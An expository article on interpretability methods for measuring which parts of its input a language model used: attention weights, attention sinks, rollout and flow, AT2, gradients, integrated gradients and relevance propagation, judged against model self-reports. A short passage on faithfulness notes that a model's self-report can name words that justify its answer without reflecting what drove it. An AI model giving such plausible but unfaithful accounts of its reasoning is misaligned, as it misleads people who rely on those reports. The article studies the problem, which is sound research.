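# Attention weights, gradients and ablation as measures of what a language model used

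## What it means for a language model to use part of its input

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer questions using text that the user supplies. Suppose a user supplies the sentence "Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859" and asks who wrote the book. The model answers "Charles Darwin". When the user asks which words it relied on, the model names "Darwin" and "published".

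A self-report is a model's own account of which parts of its input it used. Some researchers now ask for self-reports routinely. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, instructed models to end each answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON:", followed by the information the answer depended on or by "none". Researchers also have three common ways to measure which parts a model used: reading its attention weights, computing gradients of its output, or removing input and seeing what changes. These methods often rank the same words differently, so a self-report can be right by one measurement and wrong by another.

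Checking the report against the passage can show that the sentence supports the answer, since it says that Darwin published the book, but not that the model used the sentence. The model may have answered from its training alone. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give almost the same question as an example of one a model can answer this way.

### From a prompt to one next-token prediction

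A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German sentence of 12 words. Measurements give a value for each token, so anyone comparing them with a report given in words has to combine the values for each word's tokens.

The model takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", the word "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Generating "Charles Darwin" therefore takes at least two predictions, and the input for predicting "Darwin" includes the "Charles" that the model has already generated. What the model used is defined for a particular piece of output, and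 it can change from one token to the next.

A transformer (the standard design for large language models) turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the 2020 model GPT-3. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. The list may be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

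Each layer adds to the residual stream in two ways. A feed-forward block works on each position separately, while several attention heads carry information between positions. To update a position, a head assigns an attention weight between 0 and 1 to that position and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1. It also computes a value vector for each of these positions, which is the content it will take from there. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, sums the results, and adds the total to the residual stream at the position it is updating. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing which positions to take information from and choosing what information to take are separable operations.

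After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. Everything in the stream got there by addition, so the logits split into a sum as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out, and in words it is:

logits = (embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all feed-forward blocks) × output matrix

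A function called softmax then turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate tokens become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Only attention heads move information between positions, so any effect the Darwin sentence had on the answer must have passed through at least one head. This is largely why attention weights seem a natural place to look for that effect. After a few layers, however, the residual stream at each position also holds information from other positions, so a head that attends to "1859" may be reading information that came from "Darwin".

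Some predictions depend very little on any token but the most recent one. Elhage and colleagues describe a direct path from a token's embedding to the logits that bypasses every layer and tends to capture pairs like "Barack" followed by "Obama". The same path may contribute to predicting "Darwin" after "Charles".

### Three meanings of "use"

Information use, in the broad sense, means that a particular output depends on a particular part of the input. The term can cover at least three different questions.

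Using part of the input can mean drawing content from it. Attention weights help measure this because they show what share of its attention each head gave to each position. If the heads that supplied the name gave most of their weight to "Darwin" and copied the name from there, the model is right to report that it used "Darwin" in this sense, even if it would have produced the same name without the passage.

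Using part of the input can also mean that the output is sensitive to small changes in that part. Gradient attribution scores each token by how fast the output changes as the numbers in the token's embedding change. These changes are tiny and usually do not produce the embedding of a real word, so the score describes the model's response near this one input and does not directly show what the model would do with a different sentence. A model that is already nearly certain of "Charles" may barely respond to any small change, even if it took the name directly from the passage.

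Ablation tests what the output would have been without a given part of the input. The experimenter removes or replaces that part and measures the change in the output. In the version Ferrando and colleagues describe, the experimenter deletes one token, and if the predicted token's logit or probability does not change, the deleted token had no influence.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to whole pieces of information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. They call a piece influential if the model gives the answer it points to and would not give that answer with the piece withheld. Because models sample their answers with some randomness, they draw four answers without the piece. If the original answer followed the piece, the piece counts as influential when at most one of the four agrees with the piece, and as non-influential when at least three do. They leave the case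 unscored when exactly two agree. If the original answer did not follow the piece, the piece counts as non-influential.

The Darwin report probably fails under this rule, because a well-trained model would very likely say "Charles Darwin" all four times without the sentence. The correct line would then be "RELIED ON: none". Zhou and colleagues state that their test measures dependence, not internal reliance, so it does not count information that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway.

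So the same report can be true about where the content came from, unclear about local sensitivity, and false about what removal would change. This can happen even if nobody is mistaken about the model, because "relied on" covers all three. But attention weights and ablation might well have pointed to the same name if the passage had named the author of an obscure parish history, whose name no model could know from training.

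### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation that describes the model correctly is usually called "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, "Darwin" and "published" are highly plausible as the words behind the answer because a human reader would underline them, but that is not evidence that the model used them.

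Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in assessing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. They also argue that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that come with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning.

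Self-reports carry an extra risk of this kind. When the user asks which words mattered, the model runs again on a text that now includes its own answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that this later run is not guaranteed to use the internal representation that drove the answer. The model can instead name words that would justify "Charles Darwin". On an easy passage, any measurement would often pick the same words, so agreement there is weak evidence that the self-report shows what the model used.

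Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation leaves things out because it is shorter than the computation it describes, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that someone can always find an input on which the explanation does not match the model. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks and on which inputs. They also point out that every explanation that highlights words assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. "Darwin" and "published" might matter only in combination, in which case any list with a separate score for each word misdescribes the model.

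The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process in the relevant sense, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model.

### Comparing two rankings

Most studies that compare measurements look at how each one ranks the tokens, because the raw scores are in different units. A rank correlation expresses how well two rankings agree as a number from -1 to 1. The most common one in this field is Kendall's tau, which is the number of token pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (ties need a correction).

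Suppose gradient attribution ranks three words of the Darwin sentence as "Darwin", "published", "1859", and leave-one-out, which ablates one token at a time, ranks them as "Darwin", "1859", "published". The two methods agree on the order of two of the three pairs of words and disagree about "published" and "1859", so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings would give 1, exactly reversed rankings would give −1, and unrelated rankings would average about 0.

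Tau does not depend on how far apart the scores are, and it gives a swap at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as a swap at the top. If leave-one-out had instead put "published" first, "Darwin" second and "1859" last, tau would again be 0.33, even though the two methods would disagree about the most important word. Whether the disagreement is at the top or the bottom matters a lot for a self-report that names only one or two words.

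### Why machine self-knowledge needs a reference

Part of the interest in these measurements comes from research on consciousness. According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention to control it, much as it keeps a rough model of the body to move it. In this theory, when people say they are aware of something, they are reporting what the model of attention contains.

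Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, build on the theory to propose a test of whether the self-reports of the most capable AI models are true. The test uses the models' ability to model their own attention. Researchers would look inside the network for a variable that seems to represent the model's own attention, disturb it, and see whether the model's priorities and its reports both shift predictably. Normandale and colleagues do not claim that passing would show subjective experience, which they treat as a separate question. They consider only what a system can monitor in itself and report.

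Scoring a report about attention as true, though, requires a reference measurement, and the proposal does not specify which one to use. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, explains that without one, a report that is true and a report that only sounds true get the same score. Ferrara avoids this problem by altering the inside of a model and then asking the model whether anything changed, so that the experimenter knows the right answer beforehand. For the Darwin question, the experimenter has made no such change and has to measure what the model used. The choice among attention weights, gradients and ablation then partly determines which reports are scored as true.

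A model's report that matches a good reference is not necessarily self-knowledge. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a report as genuine introspection only if the model's internal states help cause the report's content. A stranger shown the Darwin sentence and the answer would also guess "Darwin", and a model that guessed the same way would match the reference without using any information about itself.

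In attention schema theory, attention means the brain's favouring of some signals over others, which affects what a person remembers and does. A transformer's attention weight is the share that one head in one layer gives to one position. It doesn't show what content the head takes from that position or whether later layers use it, so the shared name is not enough reason to use the weights as the reference for attention in the theory's sense.

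## What attention weights measure and what they leave out

An attention weight comes out of a short calculation that one head performs in one layer. To update position i, the head turns the residual stream there into a query vector, and it turns the residual stream at i and at each earlier position into a key vector. It then compares the query with every key:

score(i, j) = (query at i · key at j) / √d

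The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the number of entries. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses the weights to mix the value vectors:

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (sum of e^score(i, k) over every position k up to i)

head output at i = sum over j of weight(i, j) × value vector at j

Ferrando and colleagues write the calculation in this form for models that generate text. In this form, the value vector already has the same size as the residual stream, so the model can add the head's output directly to the stream.

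A weight of 0.3 on "Darwin" means the value vector from that position is multiplied by 0.3 in this head's weighted sum. Because the weight is a share, it also depends on the scores at other positions. A longer passage can lower the weight on "Darwin" even if its score stays the same, so a weight of 0.05 in a long document can reflect a stronger match than a weight of 0.3 in a short sentence.

The weight is an exact record of this one mixing step. Problems arise when people read it as a measure of how much a word mattered to the answer.

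### Large weights on small vectors

Each position adds its value vector, multiplied by its weight, to the mixture, and value vectors differ in length. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a comma whose value vector has length 0.5, and a weight of 0.3 to "Darwin", whose value vector has length 4. The comma adds a vector of length 0.3 and "Darwin" adds one of length 1.2, so "Darwin" contributes four times as much with half the weight.

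Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of this product instead of the weight alone. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an older language model that reads a whole text at once and fills in missing words. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads give large weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, but these tokens contributed little by the new measure. For the separator, weight and vector length had a Spearman correlation (another rank correlation from −1 to 1) of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06.

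Common words also had shorter value vectors than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT apparently reduces the influence of words like "the" by shrinking the vectors its heads take from them, which the weights alone don't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues then used attention weights and vector lengths to work out which German word a translation model was drawing on for each English word. In the best layer, the weights gave an error rate of 29.8% against reference alignments, and the lengths gave 25.0%. That supports the correction only indirectly, because the model may have drawn on a German word other than the correct translation. Length also ignores direction. A long vector may point in a direction that later layers do not respond to, or another head may cancel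 it.

### Attention sinks

In the models behind chatbots, the counterpart of BERT's separator token is the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, averaged the attention scores in Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences. Above the bottom two layers, heads throughout the model attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1. The weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is available from every later position.

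They found the effect while trying to save memory by discarding the oldest tokens of a long text. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the content of the original tokens hardly mattered.

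They think the collapse happens because discarding the sink removes a large part of the sum that softmax divides by. If a sink has a weight of 0.8, "Darwin" 0.15 and "published" 0.05, then removing the sink raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25, and the head adds five times as much of each. A sink can therefore supply almost no content and still be necessary to the model, so whether the model "used" it depends on what "used" means.

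Researchers still disagree about why sinks form. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces the sink in Llama-2-7B to around layer 2, where the first token's representation vector abruptly becomes very long and the attention weight on that token jumps. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists other proposals, including that sinks stop information from different tokens blurring together and that they give the model a stable reference point for its internal coordinates. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies several components behind the sink in that model, but other models that lack one or another of these components still have sinks, so there is probably no single mechanism.

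Deleting the first token from an attention map and rescaling the rest can leave other sinks in place. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examines 11 model families and reports weaker sinks that appear in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds that the sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 are language tags and punctuation marks, regardless of their position, and describes filtering them out as necessary before any analysis that relies on the weights. Rescaling also inflates the weights of heads that were nearly inactive. If a head has 0.95 of its weight on a sink, rescaling makes the remaining 0.05 count as much as the full attention of a head that attended mainly to the passage.

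Changes to the design of attention may make the maps easier to read. Xiao and colleagues trained small models with a dedicated placeholder token at the start of every text. One such token was enough to keep predictions stable, and an analyst would at least know where that sink was. They also tested a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets the weights add up to less than 1, but the model still needed some of its first tokens. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims that ordinary softmax makes sinks unavoidable on certain tasks. It also cites gated attention, a newer design that its developers describe as free of sinks. But if a gate can scale down what a head passes on, the map would leave out that scaling too, even if it looked cleaner.

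Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked positions over repeated steps rather than from left to right, and their attention sinks move or vanish from one step to the next. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the main sinks in these models does little damage. A filter designed for Llama-2 would therefore not transfer to these models.

### Positions and words

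An attention map labels each position with its input word. That word describes the position's content less accurately from layer to layer, because attention heads move content between positions.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They calculated how sensitive the representation at each position was to every input token, and expressed each token's contribution as a share of the total. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth and final layer. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own.

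A simple learned transformation could still recover the original token from 93% of the last-layer representations, so a position keeps a recognisable trace of its word even though most of its content comes from other tokens. The share of content attributed to each token is calculated from gradients, so any flaw in gradients as a measure also affects it.

### Different weights with the same output

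Even within a single head, different weights can produce exactly the same output. If a head's value vectors were single numbers, with 0 for "Charles", 1 for "Darwin" and 2 for "published", then weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 would give an output of 1, and so would weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. "Darwin" has the largest weight in the first set and the smallest in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same output from the head in both cases.

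Real value vectors have more entries, but Brunner and colleagues proved that different weights can still give the same output once a text is long enough. A head's value vectors can vary in only a limited number of independent directions. This number is called the head dimension and is 64 in BERT. If a text has at least two more tokens than the head dimension, some value vectors are combinations of others, and weight can move between them without changing the output. In general, infinitely many sets of positive weights, each adding up to 1, then give the same output. The exception is a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token, because the other weights are close to zero and can barely decrease. The proof gives theoretical support to experiments in which Jain and Wallace found alternative weights that left a model's decision unchanged.

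Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed the peak on the separator token in the middle layers, which fits the finding that the separator contributes little. But effective attention can be negative, so its values can't be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights positive and adding up to 1.

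*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) requires, as Brunner and colleagues did not, that the head be able to produce the alternative weights from its own queries and keys. Many of the alternatives may fail this condition. In any given run, the head also computed one particular set of weights, which an analyst can read off. But the proof by Brunner and colleagues still shows that a difference between two weights is not always a difference in what the head passed on. This limit affects most practical cases, because a prompt with a retrieved passage usually runs to far more than 64 tokens.

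### What no single map covers

BERT's standard version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 sets of weights for every position, and current models usually have many more. Different heads can give high weights to quite different words, so a map of one head's weights depends on which head was chosen. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example that uses a passage about an American football game. The model Phi-3.5-mini was asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal, and its answer listed all three of his distances. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly those three numbers in the passage, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words.

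Attention maps do not show feed-forward blocks. Ferrando and colleagues describe research that treats these blocks as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the residual stream triggers stored content. In the Darwin example, a head might collect the title *On the Origin of Species* from the user's question, and a feed-forward block might then supply the author's name. The attention map would show a large weight on the title but not that the name came from the feed-forward block.

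Attention weights also cannot explain why the output was one word rather than another, because the model computes them before the program picks the next token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". It would probably attend to words relevant to both, and its weights would be the same whichever word the program picked.

### Averaging, rollout and flow

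The simplest single score for a token is its attention weight averaged over all heads, and often over all layers too. This average counts a head with little effect on the output as much as one that copies the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that averages predict the effect of removing text fairly well for some models and very badly for others.

Averaging over layers also leaves out the movement of content between positions. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input. Both first average the attention weights across the heads in each layer. Because a layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, both then halve every weight and add 0.5 to the weight each position gives itself.

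Attention rollout treats the adjusted weights as proportions, multiplies them along each path from the final position back to an input token, and adds up the paths. Take a model with two layers and three positions: "Darwin", "published" and a final position that makes the prediction. In layer 1, "published" gives 0.6 of its attention to "Darwin" and the rest to itself, while the final position gives 0.2 to each word and 0.6 to itself. In layer 2, the final position gives 0.1 to "Darwin", 0.7 to "published" and 0.2 to itself. After the adjustment, "Darwin" can reach the final position in layer 2 along three paths:

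- directly in layer 2: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- through "published": 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105
- directly in layer 1, staying at the final position afterwards: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

The total for "Darwin" is 0.215, and the same calculation gives 0.305 for "published". In layer 2, the raw weight on "published" was seven times the weight on "Darwin". With rollout, the ratio is less than one and a half to one, because much of what the final position received from "published" had come from "Darwin".

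Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could pass through them. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the path through "published" scores 0.3 instead of 0.105. "Darwin" and "published" then tie at 0.45. Abnar and Zuidema observe that flow tends to spread its scores over a set of important tokens like this, while rollout separates those tokens more sharply.

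They tested rollout and flow on a small model that they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a symbol for an unknown word and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. At the last layer, raw attention had an average Spearman correlation of 0.29 with these ablation scores, against 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The raw weights of the first layer alone did almost as well, at 0.69. On a larger model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, they used gradients for the comparison instead, and all three correlations were weak, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

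Neither rollout nor flow suits chatbots very well. Abnar and Zuidema worked with models in which every position can attend to every other, and they warn that in a model that reads from left to right, both methods will favour the earliest tokens, which are often sinks already. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a text-generating model and reported a precision of 23.1 at finding the relevant parts of a passage, against 73.7 for its own rival method. Flow is rarely practical because, by Abnar and Zuidema's estimate, the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplies the work by 16.

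Rollout may also stop distinguishing one position from another. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, studied it in transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements. As layers accumulated, the rollout scores for different positions grew more alike, until every position had nearly the same ranking of inputs. Multiplying many tables of proportions, as rollout does, tends to have this effect whether or not the model has learned anything, so the convergence alone is not evidence about the model. The numbers may not carry over to language models, but the arithmetic is the same. Biccari and colleagues also stress that rollout leaves out value vectors and feed-forward blocks, and they decline to treat it as an explanation of the model's output.

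Some researchers have combined the fixes by running rollout on the lengths of weighted value vectors. Ferrando and colleagues report that such combinations performed well compared with gradients and ablation on text classification tests. They also note growing criticism of rollout's simple assumptions, and newer attempts to split the whole output, including the effects of feed-forward blocks, into contributions from each input token.

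### Learning how much each head counts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues take another route. Their method, AT2, gives every head its own coefficient and learns the coefficients from experiments. The score for a piece of text, such as a word or a sentence, is

score = sum over all heads of (coefficient of the head × attention of the head to that text)

where the attention is the total weight on the text's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

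To find the coefficients, the researchers ablate each of 2,000 examples 32 times, each time hiding a random set of about half the tokens from every head. They record how probable the original answer remains after each ablation, then adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens track those probabilities as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run, even when the software has not stored the attention weights and has to recompute them.

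The researchers compared AT2 with average attention, with gradients, and with a method that runs 32 to 256 new ablations for each example. In one test, they removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In the other, they checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 beat average attention and gradients and roughly matched the ablation method. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

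This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about what removing text would do. It doesn't show that attention and ablation agree when measured independently, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removing text, fit AT2's coefficients to that effect, and judge every method by it. Gradients might do better in a test that defined influence differently.

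AT2 still shares some of the gaps of attention weights. Its single coefficient per head cannot correct for a value vector that is short at a particular position. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its scores are additive, so it misses cases where two words matter only in combination.

On the Darwin question, AT2 can give "Darwin" a high score even though the model would have given the same answer without the passage. This will happen if copying heads matter in most of the training examples and attend to "Darwin", because AT2 will give those heads large coefficients. AT2 is also fitted so that its scores rise and fall with the measured effects, regardless of how large those effects are. Its scores can therefore rank the words of the passage, but they don't directly show that the correct self-report was "RELIED ON: none".

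## What gradient attribution measures

Attention weights need a further step, such as AT2's fitted coefficients, to connect them with the output. Gradient attribution starts from the output itself. The analyst chooses one number that the model computes, such as the logit for "Charles", and calculates a gradient for each entry of a token's embedding:

gradient for entry k = change in the output ÷ change in entry k, for a very small change

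If the gradient for one entry of a token's embedding is 0.3, raising that entry by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. A single backward pass, which developers also use in training, computes the gradients for every entry of every token's embedding. Unlike an attention map, a gradient accounts for every route from a token to the output, including those through value vectors and feed-forward blocks.

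### From thousands of gradients to one score

A token has as many gradients as its embedding has entries. Ferrando and colleagues describe two common ways to turn them into one score per token:

gradient norm = √(sum over entries of gradient²)

gradient times input = sum over entries of (entry × gradient)

The gradient's norm measures how strongly the output could respond to a small change in the embedding, in whichever direction has the most effect. It is never negative, so it does not show whether the token supports the output or counts against it. Gradient times input, which can be positive or negative, estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

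Suppose embeddings had only two entries. "Darwin" has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.6), while "published" has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (0.2, 0.1). The gradient norm is about 0.67 for "Darwin" and 0.22 for "published". But gradient times input gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "Darwin" and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for "published", so the two measures rank the words in opposite orders.

The gradient norm can be computed in more than one way. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) represents each token as a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and takes the norm of the gradient over that list. The score therefore also reflects how the output would respond to adding a small amount of every word that is not at that position.

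The ranking also depends on the chosen output. If "published" raises the logits of "Charles" and all its rivals equally, it gets a high score for the logit of "Charles" but a score of zero for its probability, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. The gradient of a probability also shrinks as the probability approaches 1. With two candidates, the gradient of a probability p is p × (1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits, so at p = 0.999 every token's gradient is multiplied by about 0.001. An analyst can instead score the logit of "Darwin" minus the logit of "Lyell" after the model has generated "Charles", which picks out the words that favour one Charles over the other.

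### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for a token that decided the answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example in which the output equals the input x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. This problem, called saturation, could arise in a language model if a passage mentioned Darwin so often that slightly weakening any one mention made no difference.

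Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the real input x with a baseline input b. It follows a straight line from b to x and averages the gradients along the way:

score for entry k = (x_k − b_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_k dα

F is the chosen output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the other half, so its average is 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

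This result follows from a property called completeness. The scores always add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline:

sum of all scores = F(x) − F(b)

If the logit for "Charles" is 9 with the Darwin sentence and 2 with padding tokens in its place, the scores of the sentence's tokens add up to 7. When the baseline differs from the input in only one token, that token's score equals the effect of replacing it, so integrated gradients and ablation agree. When the baseline differs in many tokens, completeness determines only the sum of their scores.

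The choice of baseline can change which words score highly. Suppose the baseline is "Alfred Wallace published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859" and its tokens line up with those of the Darwin sentence. "Published" and "1859" then score exactly zero, because x_k − b_k is zero for all their entries, and the name receives all the attribution. With padding as the baseline, "published" could score highly. Neither ranking is wrong, since the first is based on the change from Wallace to Darwin and the second on the change from padding to the full sentence.

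Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. In the saturation example, one point gives a score of 0, because that point is the real input, and three points give 0.67. Comparing the total with F(x) − F(b) helps check whether there are enough points. However, errors in individual scores can cancel and leave the total nearly correct, and tokens with close scores may be ranked in the wrong order.

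The method has revealed unexpected patterns. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The scores suggested that the model associated the word "charles" with yes/no questions, apparently because of questions about the basketball player Charles Oakley.

### Inputs that are not text

Integrated gradients averages the model's gradients at many points between a baseline embedding and a word's embedding. A point halfway between a padding token and "Darwin", for example, is not the embedding of any word, and the model was never trained on such points. The usual baseline for text, a vector of zeros, is not a valid input either. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the zero vector, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

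They also criticise tests that remove parts of an image, because the output may fall only because the network has never seen anything like the damaged image. The same objection applies to the path that integrated gradients follows. Ferrando and colleagues mention later versions that adapt the path to text, where only certain embeddings correspond to words.

It is not clear that integrated gradients are worth the extra computation. Madsen and colleagues masked the tokens that each method ranked highest, retrained the model on the masked texts, and checked whether it did worse than after random masking. They recomputed the ranking after each round of masking so that the method could find words that repeated the information already masked. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, no method was consistently better than the others. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation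 as the plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues concluded that this was rarely worthwhile. However, retraining produces a different model, so the test gives more direct evidence about whether the words were useful for the task than about whether the original model used them.

A more basic check is to replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and see whether the attribution scores change. Adebayo and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some methods' scores barely changed, which means those scores cannot explain what the network learned. They used image models, so the methods need to be tested separately on language models. In either kind of model, multiplying the gradient by the input may keep the scores similar, because the input stays the same when the later layers are randomised.

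### What complete scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness guarantees very little about what a model would do if its input changed. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature of the input, it gives each feature the score that the feature's own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

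The problem arises even with a single feature. Suppose its baseline value is 0 and its real value is 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 between these values and keeps rising beyond the real value. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the real value and keeps falling beyond it. By completeness, the feature scores 1 in both models, yet a small increase from its real value raises A's output and lowers B's. Linearity extends the example to inputs with many features, because the score stays the same when the function is one part of a sum.

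The theorem concerns a user who has to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the real input, such as "the output is sensitive to this feature" and "it is not", using only the feature's score. For any rule the user adopts,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the worst-case probability of keeping the starting hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Guessing by coin toss gives 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the score is guaranteed to do better.

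The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions that match either hypothesis near the input. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition. Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof would work for features that take discrete values, provided there are more than a few values. This matters for text because users usually want to know the effect of other words, not of slightly altered embeddings.

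The theorem does not show that integrated gradients fails on any particular language model. Trained models might have some regularity that makes the scores informative, but the user would need evidence of it. Bilodeau and colleagues looked for such a regularity in networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but did not test text. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

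The plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, the user can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of testing whether a 5% change in a group of 10 features moves the output by more than 1%. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect this sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the output cannot change too steeply. This takes a lot of computation, but it directly tests what the user wants to know.

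### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it replaces the gradient with rules for dividing up credit, called relevance. It divides the predicted token's logit among the numbers that produced it, then continues layer by layer back to the input tokens. If a number in the network is the sum 6 + 3 + 1, the three parts receive 60%, 30% and 10% of its relevance. Ideally, the total relevance stays the same at every layer.

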